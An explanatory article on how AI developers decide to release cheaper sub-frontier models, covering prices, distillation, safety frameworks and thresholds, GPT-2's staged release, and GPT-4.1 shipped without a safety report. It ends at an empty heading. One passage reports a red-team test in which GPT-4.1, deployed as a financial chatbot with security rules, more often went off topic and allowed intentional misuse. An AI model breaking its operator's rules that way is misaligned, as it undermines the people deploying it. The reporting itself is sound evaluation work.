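# Release policy for smaller AI models below the frontier

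## What counts as a smaller model, and what a release decision involves

Release policy for smaller AI models is the set of rules and habits AI developers use to decide whether to sell a cheaper model, how thoroughly to test it first, and what protections to put around it. The models are large language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text to answer questions, write code and carry out tasks on a computer. OpenAI (whose models run ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini) make some of the strongest ones, and all three have published policies on dangerous abilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon or break into a computer network. They also sell cheaper, less capable models, which often match the most capable system of a few months earlier.

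### A family of models at several prices

Developers charge by the token, a unit of text about the size of a short word, with one price for the text a customer sends in and a higher one for the text the model produces. By late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic charged nearly the same prices. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists $8 per million tokens in and $40 out for each company's top model, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. GPT-6.2 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 both cost $2 and $10, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic unveils Haiku 5.5*. Franzen's *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* (2026) reports that OpenAI launched its cheapest model, GPT-6 Luna, in September at 10 cents and 50 cents. In October, Anthropic set the same price for Claude Haiku 5.5, one-eightieth of its top model's price, at least for prompts under 100,000 tokens.

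A developer's flagship is its most capable model at a given time, and a smaller model is a cheaper, faster one that it sells below the flagship. Strictly, a model's size is its number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. Developers seldom publish that number, so outsiders infer size from price, speed and developers' descriptions.

Those signs can mislead. In November 2026 Google charged an introductory $2 and $10 for Gemini 4 Carbon, which it calls its most capable reasoning model, and $3 and $15 for Gemini 4 Neon, the faster model one step below. Alibaba's Qwen4-Max has 2.4 trillion parameters but uses only 71 billion of them on any one token, and it costs $1.50 and $4.50. Price per token is also a poor guide to what a job costs, because some models use many more tokens than others to finish it. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek's new AI model is by far the cheapest of well-known models* gives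 August 2026 estimates from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models: three cents per test for V4-Flash from the Chinese company DeepSeek, $1.86 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and $3.15 for Claude Fable 5.

### How developers make a smaller model

The simplest way to make a smaller model is to train one with fewer parameters. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) uses the rule of thumb that the computation needed to run a model is roughly proportional to its parameter count, and the computation to train it is roughly proportional to the square of that count. A model with half the parameters therefore takes about half as much computation to run and a quarter as much to train. Developers often depart from this rule on purpose by training on far more text than the standard formula for balancing model size against data recommends. The venture capital firm a16z names this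 as a major reason models have improved. Developers pay for the extra training once and recover the expense because the model is cheaper to run.

Developers can also make a smaller model by distillation, which means training it to reproduce a large model's answers to a great many questions. The smaller model acquires much of the larger one's ability. Outsiders can rarely tell which cheap models were distilled. Gundlach and colleagues offer distillation only as a possible reason why prices have fallen fastest at the higher levels of performance.

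A smaller model also benefits from being developed later, because its developer has better data and training methods by then. Developers can apply some of these methods to a whole model family at once. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the company used reinforcement learning, in which a model generates many answers and training rewards the good ones, to teach step-by-step reasoning to the large "thinking" model and its mini and nano versions.

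Developers sometimes measure training by effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. If a new method reaches the same ability with half the compute, a training run that uses it counts double. This measure helps a developer estimate how far a new model exceeds an older one. It works poorly for distilled models, because counting only the small model's own training run leaves out the compute used to train its teacher.

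### How fast a fixed level of capability becomes cheap

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, measured how fast the price of a given level of performance has fallen. It took an earlier model's score on a benchmark (a standard test), found the cheapest model at each date that scored at least as well, and fitted an exponential curve to those prices. GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023 and scored about 33% on a set of PhD-level science questions. In December 2024 a small model called Phi 4 scored 53% on the same questions and cost 12 cents per million tokens. On the fitted curve, the price of matching GPT-4's score fell by a factor of 40 a year. Across six benchmarks and several levels of performance, the yearly factor ranged from 9 to 900, with a median of 50. The fastest falls all began after January 2024, and Epoch was unsure whether they would last.

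Epoch left out reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer and so use many more tokens. Gundlach and colleagues included them and measured the price of running a whole benchmark instead of the price per token. They found that prices fell more slowly, by a factor of 5 to 10 a year between April 2024 and November 2025. Better algorithms accounted for about a factor of 3. They also found that the cost of running the most capable models rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, which helps to explain why developers also sell cheaper models. In September 2026, David Roodman and Lynette Bye published a newer Epoch AI estimate that prices fall by a factor of 13 a year.

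The lowest estimate comes from Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, who built a quality-adjusted price index for the whole market. The index fell by about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, but did not fall in the last six months. Zhu's data do not establish a decline in the price of a completed task. The estimates differ partly because Zhu averages over all the models on sale, while the other studies follow the cheapest one that reaches a given level. But the price of the cheapest model also falls more slowly in Zhu's data than in theirs. For questions of misuse, the cheapest model probably matters more than the average, because a person looking for a dangerous ability needs only one model that has it.

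Zhu also found that the prices of existing models barely moved. The price of capability fell in steps, in the months when new models were released, including GPT-4.1 mini and nano and GPT-5 mini and nano. So capability becomes cheaper largely through releases, each of which a developer has to approve.

### "Below the frontier" describes a position

A frontier model has general capability at or near the highest that any model has reached. The frontier can be the developer's own or the whole industry's, and the two can differ widely. In August 2026, for example, V4-Flash was a version of DeepSeek's flagship but scored at least nine points below the best American models on the Artificial Analysis index, which combines nine benchmarks.

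Both frontiers move quickly. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's flagship was GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol nearly matches Fable 5 on aggregated benchmarks* put it at 59 points on that index and the half-price Terra at 55, level with the earlier GPT-5.5. By late September, Sol was OpenAI's middle tier, below the new flagship Astra. GPT-6 Sol cost less than half as much as GPT-5.6 Sol and, by Franzen's account, did better on benchmarks. A year earlier, Claude Haiku 4.5 had matched the coding performance of a five-month-old state-of-the-art model at a third of the cost, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Haiku 4.5*.

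A model does not become less dangerous when a company launches a stronger one, because an untrained person would still need the same help to make a pathogen. If a flagship model can give that help in March, a cheap model of equal ability can give it in September, even if three better models exist by then. The price studies support this only roughly, since their benchmarks cover science questions, mathematics and code, but not weapons. A particular dangerous ability may become cheap faster or more slowly than general ability.

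### Frameworks, thresholds, safeguards and system cards

A safety framework is a developer's published policy linking dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework, and Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous capability at which the framework requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI has two, High and the more severe Critical. A model counts as High in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the main GPT-5 reasoning model could do this, but treated it as High as a precaution. Anthropic has grouped the required safeguards into AI Safety Levels, with ASL-3 stricter than ASL-2.

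Safeguards are measures that make misuse harder. A developer can train the model to refuse a request or answer it only in general terms, filter the model's inputs and outputs, or sell the model only to customers whose identity it has checked. Safeguards also stop some people with honest purposes. Anthropic advertised Fable 5.2 partly by saying that it blocks about 55% fewer legitimate requests than the previous version. A developer has an obvious reason to prefer light safeguards for a cheap model that customers call millions of times a day.

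A system card, or model card, is a report on a model's safety tests and safeguards that the developer publishes with the model. The GPT-5 card covers a family of models, but it concentrates on the two main ones and gives the results for the others in an appendix.

The most useful finding for a developer who wants to release a model is a rule-out, a documented finding that the model does not reach a given threshold. A carried-over rule-out is one that the developer applies to another model it judges no more capable, without repeating the full tests. The GPT-5 card describes a similar inference. OpenAI did not rerun its safety evaluations on gpt-5-thinking-pro because it considered the results for gpt-5-thinking strong proxies. But the "pro" version is the same model with more computation for each answer, so OpenAI was applying the results to a setting that was, if anything, stronger than the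 one it had tested.

### Three decisions

A release decision involves three questions: whether the developer may release the model and to whom, how much it must test and publish beforehand, and which protections the model carries once it is on sale. A developer can settle these separately, though people often ask only whether a model is "safe to release". For example, Claude Mythos 5.2 and Claude Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model at the same price, according to TecAdmin. Fable is on general sale. Mythos has fewer cybersecurity and biology safeguards, and Anthropic restricts it to organisations that have passed its verification programmes and to certain enterprise customers.

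The decisions are hardest to separate when a developer releases a model with open weights, meaning anyone can download, run and modify its parameters. The developer cannot recall the model afterwards or count on its safeguards staying in place, so it has to rely almost entirely on the initial decision to permit release. People arguing about such releases often focus on marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond that of models and tools already available.

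### Three criteria, and a case in which they disagree

Developers have three main criteria for making release decisions about a smaller model. The easiest to apply is rank, or whether the model is the most capable one, which ordinary benchmarks can usually show. The second is absolute capability, or whether the model crosses a threshold regardless of what else is on the market. The direct way to find out is to test for the dangerous ability itself. The third is comparison with a model the developer has already tested. If the new model is no more capable, the earlier results may stand in for new ones.

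Suppose a developer sells three models, Alder, Birch and Cedar, in descending order of price and general ability. It has a test, scored from 0 to 100, of how much a model helps a novice with biological weapons, and its framework sets the threshold at 60. Alder scored 85 and Birch 75, and both went on sale with strict safeguards. Cedar is new, costs a tenth as much as Birch, and would score 65 on the test.

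| Criterion | May the developer release Cedar? | How much testing and reporting? | Which safeguards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank: third of three | Yes | Little | The ordinary set |
| Absolute capability: 65 against a threshold of 60 | Only once strict safeguards are ready | Full tests for this danger | The strict set |
| Comparison: weaker than Birch | Yes, on Birch's terms | Little, since Birch's results stand in | The same as Birch's |

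A developer that decides by rank alone sells Cedar with light safeguards and never learns that Cedar scores 65 on the dangerous test, because it had no reason to run the test. Comparing Cedar with Birch leads to a better result here, but only if the developer doesn't treat the comparison as a rule-out. It can reasonably copy Birch's safeguards to Cedar. Let D be a model's score on the dangerous test and T the threshold. If D(Cedar) ≤ D(Birch) and D(Birch) < T, then D(Cedar) < T, and a rule-out for Birch also covers Cedar. But Birch scored 75, above the threshold of 60, so it has no rule-out to extend to Cedar. The comparison shows only that Cedar scores at most 75, which could be above or below the threshold.

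Even the first inequality needs support. Cedar is weaker than Birch in general, but it could still be better at one thing, and a developer that trained it heavily on biology might have made it the stronger model on this test. An answer based on rank also doesn't account for improvements in the technology. If the developer replaces all three models a year later and the new Cedar scores 90, above the old Alder, it still ranks third among the new models.

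## 2019 to 2024: smaller versions first, and commitments written for the most capable model

In February 2019 OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 but published only a much smaller version. Over the next nine months it published progressively larger ones. By 2024 developers instead tested their strongest model and treated the results as covering the weaker ones.

### GPT-2 in four sizes

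OpenAI trained GPT-2 only to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the model could continue a prompt with a page or more of coherent prose, and about half its attempts on familiar topics were reasonable. OpenAI feared that people would use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others online and mass-produce spam, so it withheld the full model's weights (its parameters), the training data and the training code. It called this an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right.

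At that point OpenAI had promised only to discuss the strategy again in six months. MIT Technology Review dates the "staged release" policy to May, when OpenAI revised its earlier refusal and began publishing successively larger versions.

| Release in 2019 | Parameters | Share of the full model |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% |
| May | 355 million | 23% |
| August | 774 million | 50% |
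| November | 1,558 million | 100% |

OpenAI first gave the two smallest sizes as 117 and 345 million, and later corrected the error in the notes to OpenAI's *gpt-2* code.

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) gives OpenAI's reasons for releasing smaller models first. Larger models write coherent text more reliably, which makes them more useful to propagandists as well as to everyone else. Starting with the small models let OpenAI see how people used them before it decided whether to release the next one. OpenAI also hoped to give researchers time to work on countermeasures and the public time to become more suspicious of what it reads.

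OpenAI judged the 355-million-parameter version riskier than the smallest one but much less risky than the full model. It released this version in May partly because many other groups could already train something similar, an early use of marginal risk to justify a release.

Between stages, OpenAI's staff monitored websites and anonymous forums where people had spread disinformation or organised hate movements. They sorted possible misusers by skill, from curious amateurs to programmers able to build a spam tool to well-funded groups such as state-backed hackers. Some people discussed misuse, but they showed little technical understanding, and the discussion had declined by mid-May. The staff found no clear sharing of malicious code. Solaiman and colleagues conceded that this method could easily miss the most skilled groups.

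OpenAI also gave four research institutions access to the larger models. When it published the 774-million-parameter version in August, OpenAI said that a finding from one of these partners, or malicious use of the model it had just released, could still stop the last stage. Terrorism researchers at one partner, the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, trained GPT-2 further and found that it could then write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism.

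OpenAI reported this result in November but still published the full model. Its partners at Cornell University had asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million-parameter version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI said the small gain from the last doubling in size, 0.19 points, made it more inclined to release the full model. It had also seen no strong evidence of misuse, but this was weaker support for release because the public had only had access to the smaller versions.

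Delaying the full release of GPT-2 offered less and less protection as other groups built similar models. By August 2019, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and Nvidia had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters. One group of students published a similar model, partly to show that it was possible. By November, other developers had released larger language models, and OpenAI said it was completing its staged release to give the field one full test case.

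Some researchers thought the staged release was overdone. Anima Anandkumar, then a research director at Nvidia, accused OpenAI of hyping its work, obstructing attempts to reproduce it and spreading fear. When OpenAI released the last version, The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019) mocked the earlier alarm.

Later writers accepted staged release but criticised how developers carry it out. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) points out that outside auditors depend on the developer for early access and might expect to lose it if they share unflattering results. It proposes that a neutral board choose who gets access. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) describes a staged release that a leak cut short. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion only through a hosted service, but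 someone leaked the weights 12 days later.

OpenAI published the weights at every stage, so it could hold back a larger version but could not withdraw one it had already released. That made it sensible to release smaller versions first. A company that only sells access to its models has less need to do this because it can switch a model off after release.

### Anthropic and the frontier

Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, who co-wrote the GPT-2 announcement, later helped found Anthropic. In its early years, the company worried less about spam and more that an impressive new model might push competing developers to move faster and take less care.

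Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) describes the resulting dilemma. Anthropic believed that some safety problems appear only in large models, so it needed to build such models, but it did not want to speed up the deployment of dangerous technology. It generally did not publish its research on improving capabilities because it did not "wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". It trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It began deploying Claude once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

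These statements describe a publishing practice and one past decision. They don't promise to stay behind competitors, but several people believed that Anthropic had made such a promise. A reader of Anthropic's essay wrote in an online discussion that an employee had described the aim as staying near the front of the pack, but not at the front, to avoid accelerating a race. Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor, reportedly got the impression from Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that the company had committed not to advance the frontier meaningfully with a launch. Others understood that Anthropic would build leading models for research and sell only second-best ones.

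The disagreement became public in March 2024, when Anthropic launched Claude 3 Opus and claimed that it beat its rivals on most common benchmarks. Critics saw the release as a broken promise. Others replied that Opus hardly advanced the frontier, since a newer version of GPT-4 scored higher on many of the same tests. *Anthropic AI made the right call* defends the release on economic grounds, arguing that if several companies have comparable products, OpenAI loses pricing power and investors split their money. Anthropic employees reportedly said that staying back had been a general aim, not an explicit commitment. The company's published statements are consistent with that account, but they don't show what Amodei told people in private.

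On any of these readings, the stance restricted only models that would lead the whole industry, because a release that merely matches what is already on sale gives competitors less reason to speed up. The complaint in 2024 was about Opus, although Anthropic had also launched two cheaper models in the same family, Sonnet and Haiku. The stance applied the criterion of rank to the industry's frontier instead of the developer's own. It was a reasonable answer to a worry about racing, but it offered no protection against misuse, because it would have allowed the release of a second-best model that could help a novice make a pathogen.

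### When a developer had to test

In September 2023, Anthropic made a different kind of commitment. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it promised to pause training or delay release whenever a model's dangerous abilities exceeded what the company's safeguards could handle (Anthropic, 2023). The policy classified Claude 2, then Anthropic's flagship, as ASL-2. Anthropic would test for ASL-3 abilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, including during training, and every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) and better tools.

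The fourfold interval came with a safety margin. Anthropic aimed to design its tests to trigger a warning when a model had about a sixth of the effective compute at which it would become dangerous. A model just short of that warning level would have to be tested again by the time its effective compute had grown fourfold, when it would still be a factor of 1.5 below the dangerous level. This margin holds only if dangerous abilities grow fairly smoothly with compute and the testers bring out most of what a model can do. Anthropic acknowledged that nobody could yet put a true upper bound on a model's capabilities.

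Anthropic wrote that these commitments mainly concerned "future more powerful versions of Claude". They did not affect its existing products, and if the company ever paused, its business partners would keep the models they already had. But it did not exempt weaker models altogether. If it discovered that a model already on sale could pass the ASL-3 tests, it would stop supplying new customers and review existing uses. Anthropic also said it would not excuse a dangerous model of its own on the grounds that other companies' language models were just as dangerous, which was the kind of argument OpenAI had made for GPT-2.

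OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, soon published similar triggers for testing. OpenAI committed in its Preparedness Framework of December 2023 to test often enough to catch any significant change in capability, including whenever effective compute more than doubled or the company made a major algorithmic breakthrough. It set no interval in months. Google DeepMind aimed in its Frontier Safety Framework of May 2024 to test after every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress.

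In October 2024 Anthropic doubled its own testing interval from three months to six. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) required a preliminary assessment of each new model to establish whether it was "notably more capable" than the last model to receive comprehensive tests. A model qualified if it showed a fourfold gain in effective compute on tests related to the risks, or if six months of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. The executive in charge of the policy could also order comprehensive tests. Otherwise, Anthropic wrote, "no further testing is necessary".

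That exemption could save a lot of work. For comprehensive tests, Anthropic had to work out how people might misuse the model and run experiments on versions without safety training, because a safety-trained model might refuse tasks it was able to do. It also had to give the testers the tools a realistic attacker would have and forecast how results might improve before the next round of tests.

### A worked example

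Suppose a developer has fully tested its flagship and now trains a smaller model with 0.3 times as much compute. Its algorithms have become three times as efficient in the meantime. The smaller model's effective compute, relative to the flagship's, is:

0.3 × 3 = 0.9

It is slightly below the model the developer has already tested, so it is far below all of the multiples. The last column of the table shows how much the algorithms would have to improve for a model with 0.3 times the compute to reach each multiple.

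| Framework | Trigger in effective compute | Trigger in time | Algorithmic gain needed at 0.3 times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | 4 times | 3 months | 13.3 times |
| OpenAI, December 2023 | More than 2 times | No fixed interval | More than 6.7 times |
| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | 6 times | 3 months of fine-tuning progress | 20 times |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | 4 times | 6 months of fine-tuning and similar progress | 13.3 times |

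If algorithms improved threefold every year, a model of this size would take about two years and four months to reach the fourfold trigger. The time triggers would come much sooner. Anthropic's October 2024 rule would require comprehensive tests if the developer finished the smaller model seven months after testing the flagship, because a model could count as "notably more capable" than a stronger one once six months had passed. Anthropic said it used calendar time because it had no good way to measure improvements in fine-tuning. OpenAI's framework could also have required a test if the company regarded the threefold gain as a major breakthrough.

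This multiplication would underrate a distilled model. Anthropic partly avoided the problem by inferring effective compute from performance. Under its 2024 policy, a model had K times the effective compute of an older model if it did as well on relevant tasks as the older model would have with K times the training compute. A distilled model that performed well would therefore get a high figure even if its own training had used little compute. But Anthropic planned to track the measure during pretraining, the first and longest phase of training, and called the method an open research question.

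As with Cedar and Birch, a figure of 0.9 is reassuring only if the flagship is below the threshold. In October 2024 Anthropic considered ASL-2 appropriate for all its models, so its flagship met that condition.

Under the same policy, if a flagship crossed the threshold and Anthropic did not yet have the ASL-3 security it needed, the company would stop training any model with "comparable or greater capabilities", defined as at least as much effective compute as the flagship. The pause would not apply to the smaller model in the example, which had 0.9 times the flagship's effective compute, though that model might well be over the threshold too. The rule on release was stricter, since Anthropic could deploy a model only if it was far enough below the threshold or had ASL-3 safeguards.

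Anthropic also counted on weaker models as a fallback if it could not protect a dangerous flagship model well enough. It might switch users to a less capable model for the risky subject, or withdraw the flagship and offer a model below the threshold instead.

OpenAI rewrote its framework in 2025, and version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July 2026, so none of these triggers should be read as current policy.

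### GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku

While these rules were in force, OpenAI released GPT-4o mini in July 2024, two months after the larger GPT-4o. It charged 15 cents per million input tokens and 60 cents per million output tokens. OpenAI said that the small model had the same built-in safeguards as GPT-4o, that it had assessed those safeguards under its Preparedness Framework, and that more than 70 outside experts had tested GPT-4o. It published the system card for GPT-4o in August, three weeks after the small model went on sale, and issued no separate card for GPT-4o mini.

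OpenAI had rated GPT-4o low on biological and cybersecurity risk, and it was probably right to infer that GPT-4o mini, a weaker model with the same safeguards, was no riskier. But customers could use GPT-4o mini for three weeks before anyone outside the company could read the full evaluation results for GPT-4o.

Anthropic announced Claude 3.5 Haiku and an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October, a week after its revised policy took effect. It reported in the announcement that it had tested Sonnet for catastrophic risks and that ASL-2 was still appropriate. The American and British AI safety institutes had also tested Sonnet. Anthropic reported no such tests for Haiku in the announcement, although it published a model card supplement covering both models. The October policy did not require comprehensive testing of Haiku, because Anthropic had just assessed a stronger model and the six-month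 clock had restarted.

The two models also had the same baseline safeguards, because the ASL-2 standard applied to all of Anthropic's models. It included training to refuse harmful requests, automated detection of misuse and a published model card. In the 2023 policy, Anthropic had promised model cards only for "significant new models", without defining "significant".

Anthropic said that Haiku beat Claude 3 Opus on many benchmarks, and quadrupled Haiku's planned price for that reason. Less than eight months earlier, critics had accused the company of pushing the frontier with Opus. Beating Opus did not in itself make Haiku dangerous, since Anthropic had also placed Opus at ASL-2.

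## 2025: GPT-4.1 without a safety report, Claude Haiku 4.5 with lighter safeguards

In 2024 a developer could reasonably treat a cheaper model as safe because even the developer's flagship was below every serious threshold. That inference weakened during 2025. In April OpenAI wrote that it would soon have systems that could create a meaningful risk of severe harm, and by October Anthropic's two newest large models had ASL-3 safeguards. OpenAI sold its cheaper GPT-4.1 without a safety report because it did not regard the model as frontier, whereas Anthropic tested its cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5 for dangerous abilities, published the scores and concluded that the model could have lighter safeguards than the company's larger models.

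### What OpenAI released

On 14 April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano. It sold them only through its API, which lets customers' own software send requests to a model, and not in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API* lists prices per million tokens of $2 for input and $8 for output for GPT-4.1, 40 cents and $1.60 for mini, and 10 cents and 40 cents for nano. OpenAI called GPT-4.1 "a leading model for coding". It planned to switch off GPT-4.5 Preview, a large and expensive experimental model, three months later because GPT-4.1 did about as well or better on many important tasks at much lower cost.

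OpenAI published these scores for the new models and some of its older ones:

| Benchmark | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o1 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhD-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 66.3% | 65.0% | 46.0% | 69.5% | 75.7% | 77.2% |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 48.1% | 49.6% | 13.1% | 36.7% | 74.3% | 87.3% |
| Repairing real software (SWE-bench Verified) | 54.6% | 23.6% | 33.2% | 38.0% | 41.0% | 49.3% |
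| Editing code in several languages (Aider, diff format) | 52.9% | 31.6% | 18.2% | 44.9% | 61.7% | 60.4% |

GPT-4.1 was well behind OpenAI's reasoning models, o1 and o3-mini, in science and mathematics, but it beat both on a test of repairing software. It did not lead the industry on that test, since The Decoder put Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet at a reported 70%. So OpenAI had a fair case that GPT-4.1's general ability was below both the company's own frontier and the industry's.

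The table also shows that a model's rank can be a poor guide to particular skills. GPT-4.1 mini cost a fifth as much as GPT-4.1 and scored less than half as high at repairing software, but it almost matched the larger model on science questions and did slightly better in mathematics.

### "Frontier" and the missing system card

OpenAI published no system card for any of the three models. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reports the company's explanation that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. That was consistent with OpenAI's promises at the time. In February, before an international AI summit in Paris, *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (OpenAI, 2025) said the company regularly published system cards for new frontier systems. The day after GPT-4.1 went on sale, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025) repeated the promise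 to publish safety findings "with each frontier model release".

The past examples OpenAI listed with that promise make it unclear what the company meant by "frontier". They included o3-mini, a small, cheap reasoning model; GPT-4.5, which OpenAI was about to retire in favour of GPT-4.1; and Operator, an agent that uses a web browser for its customer. If all of these were frontier releases, OpenAI was not using the word to mean the most capable model on the market. Perhaps it meant a release that brought something new, such as cheap reasoning or control of a browser, and regarded GPT-4.1 as an improved GPT-4o.

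In May, when GPT-4.1 reached ChatGPT, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, wrote on X that the model added no new ways of interacting with it and did not surpass o3 in intelligence. He said it therefore raised different safety considerations from a frontier model. This is a better argument than just saying that GPT-4.1 is not a frontier model, because it rests on a comparison with a stronger model that OpenAI had tested. But OpenAI released o3 two days after GPT-4.1, so GPT-4.1's first customers could not have read o3's test results.

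OpenAI also gave a different answer when CyberScoop asked about its policies for the article *Outside experts pick up the slack on safety testing*. A spokesperson pointed to passages in the new framework and to a 2023 post in which OpenAI limited its commitments to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". Under that standard, a model that only equalled the best one on sale would be exempt. According to its own published list, OpenAI had usually done more than this standard required.

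Miranda Bogen, who directs the AI governance lab at the Center for Democracy & Technology, told Goldman and Kahn that companies were using technical definitions of "frontier" as an excuse not to publish evaluations of recent, powerful models. The GPT-4.1 case at least partly supports her, because OpenAI never gave a definition that explains why GPT-4.5 needed a report and its cheaper replacement did not.

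SplxAI, an outside company that attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, tested GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 as financial-advice chatbots with the same instructions, including 11 security rules. Over more than 1,000 simulated cases, GPT-4.1 was three times as likely as GPT-4o to go off topic and allow intentional misuse. OpenAI had warned that the new model needed more explicit instructions, but adding its recommended wording to the existing prompt did not solve the problem. SplxAI got better results only by writing a new prompt from scratch, which took four to five hours.

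This concerns whether businesses can trust GPT-4.1 to follow their rules, not biological weapons or serious hacking. Many businesses were likely to replace GPT-4o with GPT-4.1 without rewriting their prompts. OpenAI could have warned them in a system card even if GPT-4.1 was far from a dangerous threshold.

### Which models the new framework covered

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated 15 April, replaced the December 2023 version, which was still in force when GPT-4.1 went on sale. Outsiders could not tell whether GPT-4.1 had met that version's compute trigger for testing, because OpenAI did not disclose the model's compute.

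The new framework has no compute trigger. It applies to any new or updated deployment with "a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold" whose risks OpenAI's existing safeguards reports do not already cover. OpenAI gave examples, and added a footnote about models derived from older ones:

| Kind of release | OpenAI's rule in April 2025 |
|---|---|
| Frontier model for external release | Always covered |
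| Agent, including one used only inside OpenAI | Covered if it substantially advances the capability frontier |
| Existing model under new conditions, such as published weights or customer fine-tuning | Covered if the earlier reports no longer reasonably apply |
| Incremental update or distilled model | Covered if it shows "unexpectedly significant increases in capability" |
| Distilled, fine-tuned or quantised version of a model already found to be below High | Ordinarily no additional safety measures, unless OpenAI has reason to suspect a significant increase in capability |

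(To quantise a model is to store its parameters less precisely, which makes it cheaper to run.)

OpenAI runs automated tests on every covered model and compiles the results into a report for its Safety Advisory Group, a committee of senior staff. The group can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for slower and more expensive work, such as tests by human experts. It also decides whether the framework covers a model when that is unclear. OpenAI promised to publish results for "major deployments" but did not define the term.

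OpenAI's capability thresholds do not depend on how a model ranks against others. In biology, OpenAI compares the help a model gives a novice with the help available from 2021 tools, so a small model can still reach the threshold even if stronger models are already on the market. OpenAI considers rank earlier, when it decides which models to test.

Critics of the framework tended to underrate the footnote's design. It lets a distilled model inherit a rule-out only if the original model was below High, so it would not have excused Cedar, whose stronger relative Birch was over the threshold. Its weak point is the exception that OpenAI tests a derived model again if it has reason to believe that capability has risen significantly, because a company that skips the tests will find fewer such reasons.

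Small updates could also add up. Suppose OpenAI tests a model that scores 50 on a scale where the threshold is 60, and then releases five updates that each add 3 points. The last one scores 65, though no single update looked significant. Under a strict reading, the footnote prevents this, because it exempts only versions of a model that OpenAI has already found to be below High. The first update would be exempt, but the second would not, because it derives from an untested model. A looser reading would exempt all five. Anthropic's 2024 policy avoided the ambiguity by always comparing a new model with the last one to receive comprehensive tests.

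Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, objected that the framework no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models, and accused the company of "quietly reducing its safety commitments". He was otherwise glad to see the framework updated. CyberScoop quotes him accepting that people could disagree about whether such tests were needed, and that it was better to drop a commitment than to keep it and not follow it. He wanted OpenAI to be clearer that it had dropped this one. The footnote supports his reading in ordinary cases, but still allows for tests after a significant gain.

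### Whether GPT-4.1 complied

OpenAI could defend the release under the new framework's general rule. It wrote in April that even without safeguards, its most advanced models were not yet capable enough to pose severe biological or cybersecurity risks. If that was true of o1 and GPT-4.5, it was probably true of GPT-4.1, which had less scientific knowledge than either. The argument is weaker for cybersecurity, because GPT-4.1 was better than both at repairing software. Still, repairing 55% of a set of software faults falls short of the High threshold for cybersecurity, which requires a model to automate either whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and use of important vulnerabilities.

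The rule on incremental updates is harder to apply. GPT-4.1 scored 21 points higher than GPT-4o at repairing software, which is surely a significant increase. OpenAI could reply that the increase was not *unexpected*, since it had trained the model to be good at coding. That would be an odd reason to skip a test, because an increase is no less dangerous when the developer intended it. But the wording probably made no difference here, because the general rule would cover an expected increase if it plausibly brought the model to a threshold.

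OpenAI's release of three new models to replace GPT-4.5 for its API customers looks like a major deployment in the ordinary sense. But if the framework did not cover GPT-4.1, OpenAI may have had no results to publish. It is unclear from OpenAI's statements whether it tested the model privately or whether the Safety Advisory Group ever ruled on the model's status.

Releasing GPT-4.1 without a safety report probably complied with the text of OpenAI's framework, partly because so much of that text depends on OpenAI's judgement. Cost is a weaker explanation for the missing report. OpenAI said it was building automated tests because it was releasing models more often, and a company with such tests could run them on GPT-4.1 and publish the results in a page or two.

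OpenAI's treatment of o4-mini suggests that being small and cheap did not exempt a model from testing. The company released this small reasoning model on 16 April together with the larger o3, tested both under its new framework, and published one system card for the pair. Readers could look up o4-mini's own results instead of inferring its risks from o3's. The Safety Advisory Group found that neither model reached High in any of the three areas the framework tracked: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

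### Claude Haiku 4.5 and the end of a shared standard

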